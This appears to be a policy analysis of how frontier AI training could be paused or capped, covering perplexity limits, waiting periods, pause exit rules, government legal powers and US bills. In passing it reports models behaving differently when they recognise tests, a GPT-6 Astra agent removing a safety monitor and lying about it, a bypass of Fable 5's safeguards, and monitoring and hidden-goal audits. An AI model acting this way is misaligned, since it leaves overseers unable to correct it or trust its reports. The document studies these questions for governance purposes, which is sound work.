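Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI expects models to get better at telling when developers are evaluating or training them. A low score is therefore weaker evidence that a model is safe than a high score is that it is dangerous.

PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that the results of capability tests also tend to arrive late. Developers can test partly trained versions of a model, but a capability threshold is still more likely to stop the next training run than the one that produced the dangerous model.

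Amodei wants government agencies or licensed outsiders to do the testing. thezvi doubts that tests and audits will constrain companies at all, and thinks companies could easily game the accompanying risk reports. He notes that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 separate from its own safety policy, and takes this as a sign that a company may write one document to comply with the law and work from another.

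### Perplexity

Researchers calculate perplexity from the probabilities that a model gives to the tokens of a text it has not seen. Suppose the model gave probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the three tokens that came next. Their product is 1/64. The perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. It is a cube root because there are three tokens. The model did as well as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. A perfect predictor would score 1.

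Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, called log-perplexity or cross-entropy loss, which is about 1.39 for a perplexity of 4. Pretraining works by reducing this number. Developers can often predict it for a large run from smaller ones, as OpenAI did for GPT-4, so a perplexity limit could apply before a run begins.

On 22 November 2026, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed perplexity as a common measure for AI developers and published some of OpenAI's figures. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) adds that a later model, at about 0.76, began to solve open mathematics problems, and that OpenAI expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68. If these scores are natural logarithms of perplexity, the typical probability that a model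 gave to the correct token rose from 37% with GPT-3.5 to 47% with the later model, and would reach about 50% in the new range. These differences look small compared with the changes in what the models could do. Pachocki concedes that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which score, and that OpenAI does not know what will come next.

Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross the first until they can understand and monitor AI well enough to meet a concrete milestone. More limits would follow, each with its own milestone. He sees this as urgent because AI could produce a rapid succession of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, while monitoring improves more slowly. He had already written in September that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling "at maximum speed for much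 longer", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

Perplexity's most serious weakness is that it measures only pretraining. Training a model to reason step by step makes it far more capable without lowering its perplexity, as Pachocki acknowledges. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi reads OpenAI's chart as showing little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. A perplexity limit set just beyond GPT-4 in 2023 would have held back the larger GPT-4.5 but allowed most of the progress of those years. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the chart's shape is partly an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI admits that it tested the models on a small amount of data.

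Different companies' scores are hard to compare, partly because their models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one model splits a phrase into two tokens and gives each a probability of 1/2, for a perplexity of 2. If another treats the phrase as a single token with a probability of 1/4, its perplexity is 4, although both models give the phrase the same overall probability. Measuring the loss per character would remove this problem, but companies would still have to test on the same text. That text would have to stay secret, because a model that had trained on it would get an artificially good score. OpenAI uses its internal code, which outsiders can't see. An independent body could keep a secret test set for everyone, if the companies let it run their models.

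A third difficulty is that nobody knows the lowest possible score, which Mint's *Explained* lists among Pachocki's own caveats. As models approach it, smaller improvements in score will bring larger jumps in ability, so limits set at equal intervals would allow increasingly large jumps.

Perplexity has one clear advantage over compute as a measure. It reflects efficiency gains that a compute cap misses, provided they improve pretraining. A METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, told thezvi's readers that much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

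### What OpenAI left open

Altman and Brockman's statement of 30 November built on Pachocki's suggestion. Their proposed limits would rise as people's abilities and safety methods improved, and developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each threshold. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that the two men want limits partly because they think people could lose control even of a perfectly aligned AI if it became too hard to understand. The criteria for the first threshold would focus on monitorability, meaning whether people can still see what a model is doing.

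Neither document gives a number at which a run would have to stop. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* notes that Pachocki gave no initial limit or starting date. Diario TI says that Altman and Brockman did not specify where the first limit should be or who would check it. An obvious candidate is a log-perplexity just above 0.70, which would stop a run before it reached the range where OpenAI expects new capabilities, but OpenAI has not proposed it. In a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman called the plan "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot.

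Amodei has welcomed the perplexity measure as a step towards a shared metric. If the companies agreed on a numerical limit in 2027, they could end up stopping a run soon after announcing it, because OpenAI's models are already close to the range that worries Pachocki.

### Waiting periods

Anthropic's experimental 14-day wait starts when a new frontier model finishes training. During the wait, the company may still use the model for safety, alignment and security work. Amodei has proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days, required by law, for models significantly more capable than their predecessors. UA.News reports that a government agency could extend this period substantially and that exceptions for safety work would be narrow.

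Amodei compares the wait to a reactor's control rods, which absorb neutrons so that each atom that splits sets off fewer others. The wait would likewise limit "the speed of the AI automation loop", a phrase Gupta quotes in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*. The comparison is fair, because if every model had to wait 90 days before helping to build its successor, there could be at most about four generations a year, however good the models became at research. With a 60-day wait the maximum would be six, and with a 14-day wait it would be 26.

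At today's speed, a 14-day wait would slow development only slightly. If a generation takes four months, the wait would lengthen the cycle by at most 12%, and a 90-day wait would lengthen it by at most 75%. The real delay would be smaller, because people and older models would continue the research. The rule would matter more if the loop became much faster, which is the danger that concerns Amodei. Safety experts quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) argue that his plan as a whole would fail to stop the most dangerous advances.

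The main objection to Anthropic's version is that the company itself decides what counts as safety work. Even a company acting in good faith would find this hard to decide. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers, began partly as alignment research and then made chatbots commercially useful. A tool that shows why a training run is going wrong can make the next model both safer and more capable. A company under pressure could move a lot of ordinary research into the exempt category without lying outright.

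Embedded evaluators could help by reviewing how the company used a model during the wait. They would need access to individual research projects, which is much more intrusive than checking whether a training run has started. A law would also have to define "significantly more capable", or a developer could take several small steps and claim that none was significant. It would have to define when training ends too, since developers can start using a model while still training it.

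### Four ways to end a pause

A pause can end on a fixed date, at a safety milestone, when a regulator finds that it is safe to resume training, or by a vote. The choice determines what happens if people can't agree on whether to end the pause. A pause with a fixed date ends then unless somebody extends it, while one with a milestone continues until somebody shows that the milestone has been met.

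Everyone can check a fixed end date, but the date has no connection to the risk, and developers can spend the pause preparing for a burst of training when it ends. A regulator can respond to new evidence, but needs enough expertise to judge it and enough independence to withstand pressure from companies that are losing money every week. A legislative vote gives the decision to end the pause more legitimacy, though legislators will be thinking about jobs, elections and China as well as safety.

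Finke's paper, subtitled "Objectives and Exit", examines when to relax or end an agreement between NATO members and China that caps training compute. It surveys arms-control and environmental treaties, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Paris Agreement, and finds none with specific criteria for ending the whole treaty once it has achieved its purpose. The treaties mainly set out how a dissatisfied state can leave. Finke then grades possible conditions for relaxing the cap by their accuracy (how well they track the real risk) and sovereignty (how much freedom they leave each state).

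| Condition for relaxing the cap | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| A global AI development project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| No condition | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
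| Conditions to be specified later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

Finke ranks accuracy as the most important of the four, and on that basis the best is progress in preparedness, which covers safety research and society's ability to cope with AI. But Finke does not recommend a particular test of preparedness. The paper instead proposes a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the cap. If the parties rejected those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A state could withdraw after extraordinary events with four months' notice, which is about the shortest time anyone has taken to build a frontier data centre.

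This is sensible for a treaty that nobody has drafted yet, but it leaves the hardest question for later. Also, if an extension needs every signatory's consent, a government that wants to resume training can reject both the conditions and the extension, and wait for the agreement to expire. Finke suggests that a subset of the signatories could decide, which would reduce this problem if that government were not in the subset.

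### Could anyone verify a milestone today?

Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other models read the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. In October OpenAI disclosed that a GPT-6 Astra agent had removed a safety monitor from some code and lied about it, which is the kind of behaviour that monitoring needs to catch. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports Brockman's warning that chain-of-thought monitoring may work less well as models do more of their computation without writing it down.

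Nobody could certify a successor today, because there is no agreed test for one. Researchers could design part of such a test. One team would train some models to have hidden goals, and a second team would try to find those goals without knowing which models had been altered. The score would be the share of hidden goals the second team found. Companies would have to agree on a passing score, and on whether a team that finds planted goals is likely to find goals that arise by accident.

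Resistance to misuse is easier to measure. Finke describes an experiment in which paid testers spent 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers from a protected model, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developer opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. Any developer could repeat a test like this, but the paid testers' result would have been a poor reason to end a pause.

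Two other proposed milestones are further off. A mathematical proof that a model is safe would be convincing, but many developers treat the problem as intractable. Interpretability researchers hope to list all the concepts a model uses, but have no agreed way to tell when the list is complete. Counts of AI incidents are already available, and one database recorded 370 in 2025. But a year with few incidents under a pause would show only that existing models were fairly safe, and someone who wanted the pause to continue could cause an incident on purpose.

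Security milestones are the most practical because an outside team can check whether a company keeps its model weights on an isolated cluster, and can try to steal them. In January, embedded evaluators could therefore give a useful opinion on weight security, which is half of Anthropic's reason for delaying its training run. The other half is better alignment, for which the company would still have to set its own standard.

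## Powers that governments already have

No American or European law plainly lets an official order a developer to stop training a model. A US president who wanted a national pause in 2027 without waiting for Congress would have to adapt statutes written for wartime production, sanctions or sensitive exports. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock et al., 2024) ranked the federal options by their usefulness for overseeing AI, with the Defense Production Act, export controls, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, conditions on federal funding, and the Federal Trade Commission's consumer protection powers ranked highest. The Institute for Law & AI, which published the memo, still thought robust oversight would almost certainly need new legislation.

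### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government forced a frontier model out of use. On 9 June Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners in defensive cybersecurity. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny both models to all foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, including its own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order did not include details of the security concern. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

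The government was undoubtedly responsible. Bloomberg published the order four days later, and Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the signature as that of Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. Polymarket, a betting site, later asked whether the government would remove public access to "another" major model in 2026. That wording accurately describes the effect of the June order, but the order itself covered only foreign nationals, and Americans lost access because of how Anthropic complied. In early July, Orrery, which tracks such markets, showed a price of 44 cents, implying a 44% probability, but traders had staked only about $5,500.

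The two sides disagree about whether the danger justified the order. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) quotes David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, as saying that the technique made a "cyber weapon" operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the safeguards or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models could find the same software flaws, and that every model it tested could reproduce the one working exploit. If so, the order denied attackers very little, but most of the published evidence comes from Anthropic.

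The government eased the order on 26 June with a second letter that let selected American organisations use Mythos 5. It lifted the order on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models, warnings about serious misuse and computing power for testing. The controls had lasted 18 days, and Fable 5's users regained access on 1 July. Fortune (2026) reported that Lutnick confirmed the decision himself.

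### Can export controls stop training?

The June order was an "is informed" letter, which the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses to tell an individual company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Such letters take effect immediately, without public consultation. BIS had already used them to restrict Nvidia's chip sales to China, and HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) describes their use as increasing.

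The Commerce Department cited two provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Section 744.22 of the export regulations allows a licence requirement when an item might reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using either provision to cover every foreign person.

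A court would probably first ask whether using a model over the internet is an export. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that it is not, because the user receives answers but not the weights. BIS advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

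Commerce could reply that foreign developers can copy a model's abilities by training their own models on its answers (distillation). But the Harvard essay points out that the regulations do not treat giving finished software to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though engineers can reconstruct source code from it. Rozenshtein finds the government's authority at least plausible. The regulations cover information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and some answers about cyberattacks might qualify. This would support a ban on certain answers better than a ban on all foreign access.

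No judge has settled the question. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June. It claimed that the order exceeded the government's statutory powers (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US*, 2026). Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, 2026). Future challengers will find it hard to win quickly because Congress exempted export control decisions from most ordinary judicial review of agency action. A company has to show that officials exceeded the statute or violated the Constitution.

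The June order left Anthropic free to train its next model. An American company that trains a model in an American data centre exports nothing unless foreign nationals on its staff handle the technology. Export regulations treat giving these employees controlled technology as a "deemed export" to their home countries, and model weights fit the definition of technology much better than a chatbot's answers do. The Commerce Department could therefore require a licence before foreign researchers worked with an unreleased model's weights. This might slow a training run badly, because frontier developers employ many foreign researchers, but American citizens and permanent residents could continue the work.

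Export controls are much better suited to slowing training by Chinese companies. In November 2026 BIS issued a rule on chips going to data centres that rent computing power to companies based in China. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of "total processing performance". That equals about 760 Nvidia H100 chips, at about 15,800 units each, which is less than 1% of the 100,000 that Fithian thinks GPT-6 Astra needed. The rule also removed the only standing control on model weights, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains. To restrict an American developer's weights in 2027, Commerce would probably have to send another individual letter.

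### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 comes closest to giving the president power over domestic AI training. Section 101 lets him require companies to put defence orders ahead of other work, and lets him allocate "materials, services, and facilities" to promote national defence. Under Commerce's regulations, an allocation order can require a company to stop making something or to stop using particular facilities. As written, these powers could let the president forbid a developer to use a data centre for a training run, or order so much computing time for the military that the developer had none left for training.

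Pentagon leaders discussed using the act as leverage in this way while pressing Nvidia to reinstate its chief executive, according to a Washington Post report relayed in Attack of the Fanboy's *Did the Pentagon consider using the Defense Production Act*. One unnamed official said the government could force Nvidia to move more of its production to military projects. Another denied that the discussions had happened.

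A court might well reject a Defense Production Act order whose purpose was to stop training. Congress wrote the act to get more goods to the military, and its rules on allocation are meant for shortages. The act's definition of national defence includes homeland security, so the government could argue that a pause would prevent attacks on American infrastructure. But in recent years the Supreme Court has demanded clear authority from Congress when the executive claims a power of great economic importance. In 1952 it stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War. The act's power to requisition property lapsed in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense.

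The government can use the Defense Production Act more easily to collect information than to stop AI development. In 2023 President Biden invoked it to make developers of the largest models report on their training and safety tests (Bloomberg Law, *Biden’s AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight*, 2023). Trump revoked that order in January 2025. A new reporting order would not stop any developer, but the government would learn from the reports which training runs a later pause order had to cover.

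The act could also reduce the antitrust risk of a coordinated pause. Under section 708, the president can sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors when he finds conditions that may pose a direct threat to national defence. Companies that keep to such an agreement have a defence against antitrust claims. The attorney general must first find that no agreement less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose. The government used this section in 2020 to coordinate supplies of medical equipment. Nobody has tested whether an agreement to reduce production would qualify. Even so, section 708 is the best existing route for companies that want to pause together, and using it would require the president's support but no new law.

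Section 708 of the Defense Production Act has no expiry date, but most of the act was due to expire on 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). Trump invoked the act for oil production on 22 October, according to The Straits Times' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*, which suggests that Congress had renewed it by then.

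### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 is the basis of most American sanctions. The president must first declare a national emergency over an unusual threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad. He can then block transactions in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) is a poor fit for a training run by an American company on American soil, because the government would have to explain why the threat came from abroad. It could point to the developer's foreign shareholders, or to chips that a foreign fund had paid for, but would still have to show how these made the threat foreign. The Berman Amendment also forbids the use of IEEPA to restrict "informational materials", which might include a model and its answers. In February 2026 the Supreme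 Court ruled that IEEPA did not authorise Trump's tariffs, so the justices are unlikely to read a power over domestic research into it. An article in Lawfare on whether a president could require vetting of new models dismisses "fairly easily" both IEEPA and the Communications Act of 1934, which gives the president wartime powers over communications networks.

The act would work better against a training run abroad. Sanctions on a Chinese developer could cut it off from American cloud services and investors, but it could keep training on chips it already had.

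Any of these powers would face constitutional objections. Mark and Scher argue in *Governing AI R&D* (2025) that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, and that classifying AI research as secret would be a "classic prior restraint" on speech. A halt to training might fare better in court than a ban on publishing research, because it restricts the use of machines.

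### Informal pressure

The government has also influenced developers without issuing a formal order. In late June 2026, while the controls on Anthropic were in force, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request. The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July, according to an Axios report cited by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. The think tank argues that OpenAI's consent was only partly voluntary because the company had seen what happened to Anthropic.

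An executive order of 2 June set up voluntary reviews of new models. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* notes that the order disclaimed mandatory licensing. The administration still blocked Fable 5 ten days after the order. Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that officials resort to emergency controls and private pressure because they lack proportionate remedies.

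The same pressure could stop a training run within a day if the White House wanted it to. Trump opposes restrictions on AI, so the White House would probably do this only after a serious incident. If a developer stopped at the government's request, this would formally be a company pause. The developer would have no order to challenge in court, and it could resume whenever the pressure eased.

### State laws

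California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, are mainly transparency laws. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework. California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but the law gives no official the power to stop a training run. A stricter California bill, SB 1047, would have let the attorney general ask a court to halt dangerous activity, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

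New York's legislature at first voted to forbid developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The ban would not have stopped them from training one. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the law closer to SB 53. Developers will have to report safety incidents within 72 hours, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

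A state that ordered a halt would have limited reach, because a developer could move its training run to a data centre elsewhere. This would be a particular problem for Illinois, which has a frontier AI measure, SB 315, but where no leading developer has its headquarters. The order would also invite a challenge under the Constitution's commerce clause, which limits how far a state can burden business in other states. The Justice Department has a task force for contesting state AI laws.

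### The European Union

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Its strongest power, in Article 93, is to ask a provider to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. Although the article calls this a request, the Commission can fine a provider that refuses.

The Commission would normally begin by demanding documents under Article 91. If these are not enough to judge compliance, or if it suspects a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, after consulting a board of national representatives. An alert from a scientific panel can prompt an evaluation. The provider must give access to the model, including its source code if necessary. The Commission may then negotiate with the provider and make the provider's promises binding. It can require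 a provider to reduce a systemic risk only if the evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern".

Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must first send the company its preliminary findings and hear its reply, and the Court of Justice can cancel or change the fine. This process can take years. Under a comparable law on online platforms, the Commission opened proceedings against X in December 2023 and fined it two years later.

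The Commission could not use these powers to halt a training run, even one in the EU, because Article 2 excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. In its guidelines, the Commission expects providers to manage risks from the start of a large pretraining run, but it can act on a breach only once the Act applies to the model. An American developer that lost the European market could keep selling the model elsewhere and using it for research. The threat of losing European customers might persuade a company to improve its safeguards, but the company would probably need to keep training to do so.

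### China and the United Kingdom

China's published rules on generative AI cover services offered to the public. Providers of influential services must pass a security assessment, and regulators can suspend a service that breaks the rules. Developers that do not serve the public are exempt, so the rules do not require a license to train a model. In practice, Beijing can stop a company without a specific rule. In 2018 the science ministry ordered the biologist He Jiankui to stop work after he announced the birth of gene-edited babies, and in 2021 regulators stopped approving new video games for more than eight months. Beijing could order AI developers to stop just as quickly, but outsiders might not learn of the order or be able to confirm that it had worked.

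Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, has no law for halting frontier training. Ministers can block the sale of an AI company on security grounds, and the government's AI Security Institute relies largely on developers' cooperation to test models. Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, ministers could make regulations prohibiting specified activities in an emergency that threatened serious damage to human welfare. Parliament would have to approve the regulations within seven days, and they would lapse after 30 days unless ministers made new ones. Courts would expect evidence that the emergency had begun or was about to begin, and a forecast of dangerous AI might not be enough. The regulations would also not apply to data centres abroad.

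| Power | Activity it can stop | Speed | Main legal weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| US export control letter | Foreign access to a model or its weights | Same day | Using a model remotely may not be an export |
| Defense Production Act | Possibly domestic training, by reallocating data centres | Days, unless a court blocks it | Congress meant it to increase defence supplies |
| IEEPA | Dealings with foreign developers | Days, after declaring an emergency | Needs a foreign threat and a foreign interest in the property |
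| Informal US pressure | Anything a developer agrees to stop | Hours or days | Not binding |
| California and New York laws | No training; they penalise failures to report or disclose | Months | They contain no power to halt a run |
| EU AI Act | Sale of a model in the EU | Months or years | Excludes development before a model reaches the market |
| Chinese administrative order | Training or services in China | Days | Little published legal basis, and hard for outsiders to check |
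| UK emergency regulations | Training in the UK | Days | Need an actual or imminent emergency; lapse after 30 days |

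## New laws proposed in the United States

Existing statutes do not clearly give officials the power to stop a training run, but Congress could pass a law that does. By early December 2026, members had proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence combined with a pause on advanced AI, as well as several bills that would let an agency block dangerous models. Any bill that Congress has not passed when its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in the next Congress. Democrats will control that Congress, but President Trump can veto its bills.

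### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September. It would impose a pause directly, whereas the rival bills would leave that decision to officials. The bill would permanently ban developing or deploying superintelligence, and would halt development of "advanced AI" until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was running and had written safety rules. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that developers would then need federal approval before deploying an advanced system.

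Sanders and Casar seem to have narrowed their definition of superintelligence before introducing their bill. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary from early September, defined it as AI that could "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Today's frontier models arguably meet that test. Their later press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes AI that exceeds human performance "across most domains". Both versions also cover AI that could disempower humanity, for instance by overthrowing the US government. Neither specifies whether AI is to be compared with an average person or with the best expert in each field, a difference that could amount to several model generations.

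The summaries also give no compute threshold for "advanced AI", so it is unclear which training runs would stop. Casar says the bill would immediately halt certain dangerous capabilities, including "the capacity for AI to develop new AI instead of humans". That description is hard to apply to a company that has automated only part of its research. At Anthropic, for example, Claude writes more than 80% of the code merged into the company's systems, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), but people still direct the work.

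The new department would have cabinet rank and a board of scientific advisers. It would monitor frontier models at every stage of development and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as evading a shutdown command. If somebody built a superintelligence despite the ban, the department would supervise its destruction. Individuals who broke the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for illegally developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) describes as a legal action to dissolve the company and cancel its charter.

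The pause could last for years, because it would end only when the department had finished its rules. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010. The bureau opened a year later and issued its main mortgage rules in January 2013. If the AI department took as long, a pause that became law in mid-2027 would last until about the end of 2029. A president who disliked the pause could shorten it by having the department write weak rules quickly, because the pause would end even if the rules did not make AI safe.

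Some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have endorsed the bill, but it has made little visible progress. On 2 December Sanders was still urging the Senate to act, calling AI a "national emergency" in a speech (Phillips, 2026, *Call Me A Radical*). He will probably chair the Senate's health, education and labour committee next year, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. This may not help the bill much, because the Senate could send it to another committee. His March bill on data-centre construction went to the Commerce Committee (U.S. Senate, 2026).

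### Amodei's power to block

Amodei's plan to block training when safeguards fall behind grew out of a June 2026 proposal that covered only deployment. *Policy on the AI Exponential* used the Federal Aviation Administration as its model. Independent testers would examine large models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse a release only because of these risks, and the law would include protections against political favouritism.

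In November he extended the power to training and to a company's internal use of its models. The Hugging Face break-in began during an internal test with a model that OpenAI had not released, so a power to block only releases would have come too late to prevent it.

The November plan would let the government block a model if tests show an unacceptable risk, according to the summary in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026). The government could also block a model that passes a capability threshold if its developer has not met the safety and security requirements for that level, even if the model poses no imminent danger. This capability rule makes a pause much more likely, because an agency could apply it before anything had gone wrong. Developers would also have to assess the risks before training began, admit embedded evaluators and observe the 60-to-90-day waiting period.

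A fixed moratorium would stop every developer until the same date. Under Amodei's rule, a company with good safeguards could keep training while a careless rival had to wait, which would give both a strong reason to spend more on safety. But an agency would have to judge each company's safeguards, and there is no agreed test for whether a model is well aligned, whereas a moratorium would only require checking that training had stopped. Casar, who prefers a ban, responded to Amodei's essay the same day by saying that laws are better than blog posts (as quoted by Common Dreams).

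The need for judgement also makes regulatory capture possible, in which the companies an agency oversees gain control of its decisions. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, told Freedom Bunker's readers that Amodei wrote at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who would control it. He expects large companies to write the rules and shut newcomers out. Hot Air argues that the only people qualified to audit frontier models come from a safety movement with close ties to Anthropic. If so, The American Conservative's doubts about METR's independence would apply to every evaluator. Employing the evaluators in government would only partly solve this, because they could still hope for a job at Anthropic afterwards.

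### The other bills in Congress

Three bills proposed in the weeks after the November elections are closer to Amodei's plan than to a ban. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require tests of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is less strict and would set no binding federal safety standards. Both would leave testing to independent organisations.

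The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by two Democrats and a Republican, is the proposed law most relevant to a pause. The act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external use. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models, could impose "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to development. CAISI could also require a set level of human oversight, and Hashim and colleagues think this power would let it ban fully automated AI research.

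Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it became law. If Trump signed it in March 2027, CAISI could not limit the growth of training runs until September 2028. But the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt development almost as soon as the act was signed, so a pause under this act in 2027 would probably have to be an emergency one.

An older bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, deals mainly with models already in use. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in July. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that developers would have to keep the ability to shut down their systems and report serious incidents within 15 days. The Department of Homeland Security could then order a slowdown or shutdown. The bill covers only systems offered to third parties, and only incidents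 outside structured testing. The Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI disclosed two days before the bill was introduced, meets neither condition.

Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed licensing AI companies as well as models. Under the framework she published in October, Congress would decide whether to charter any AI company valued at $1 billion or more, and a new authority would decide for smaller ones. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that companies would have to renew their charters every ten years and get federal approval before releasing high-risk systems. The framework does not define "AI company", so a hospital that builds its own diagnostic software might need a charter.

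Neither Schiff nor Jayapal would require a licence for each training run. Altman came closer in May 2023, when he asked the Senate for an agency to license AI development above a certain level of capability. The capability limits he and Brockman proposed on 30 November 2026 would, like a licence, put the burden of proof on the company.

### A run ten times larger than the last

Suppose a company's last model took 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, the illustrative figure for GPT-6 Astra, and it plans a run of 1.3 × 10^28. It would need a million chips of the same type for five months. At an assumed $2 an hour per chip, the computing would cost $48 million a day.

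| Law | What the company must do | If the agency does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on superintelligence, with a pause until rules exist | Shelve the run | The run stays shelved |
| Licence before training | Apply, and prove that its safeguards are adequate | The run cannot start |
| Conditional power to halt | Submit a risk assessment | The run starts on schedule |

Under the Sanders bill, the company would almost certainly have to wait for the department's rules. Even then, it could not be sure that a new model would fall short of superintelligence, because it can measure a model's abilities only after training it. Executives who risk 20 years in prison would probably stay well below the legal limit. The ban would therefore restrict more training than its definition covers, which supporters may see as an advantage.

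Requiring a licence would delay a training run even if the company's safeguards were excellent. A 90-day review would cost $4.3 billion if a million chips stood idle throughout, but the real cost would be much lower because the company could apply early or use the chips for inference. A rival that already had a licence would gain from every week of delay and could use the agency's hearings to prolong it. Licensing is therefore the design most open to regulatory capture by established companies. It is also the safest design if the agency is short of staff, because no run could begin until the agency had examined it.

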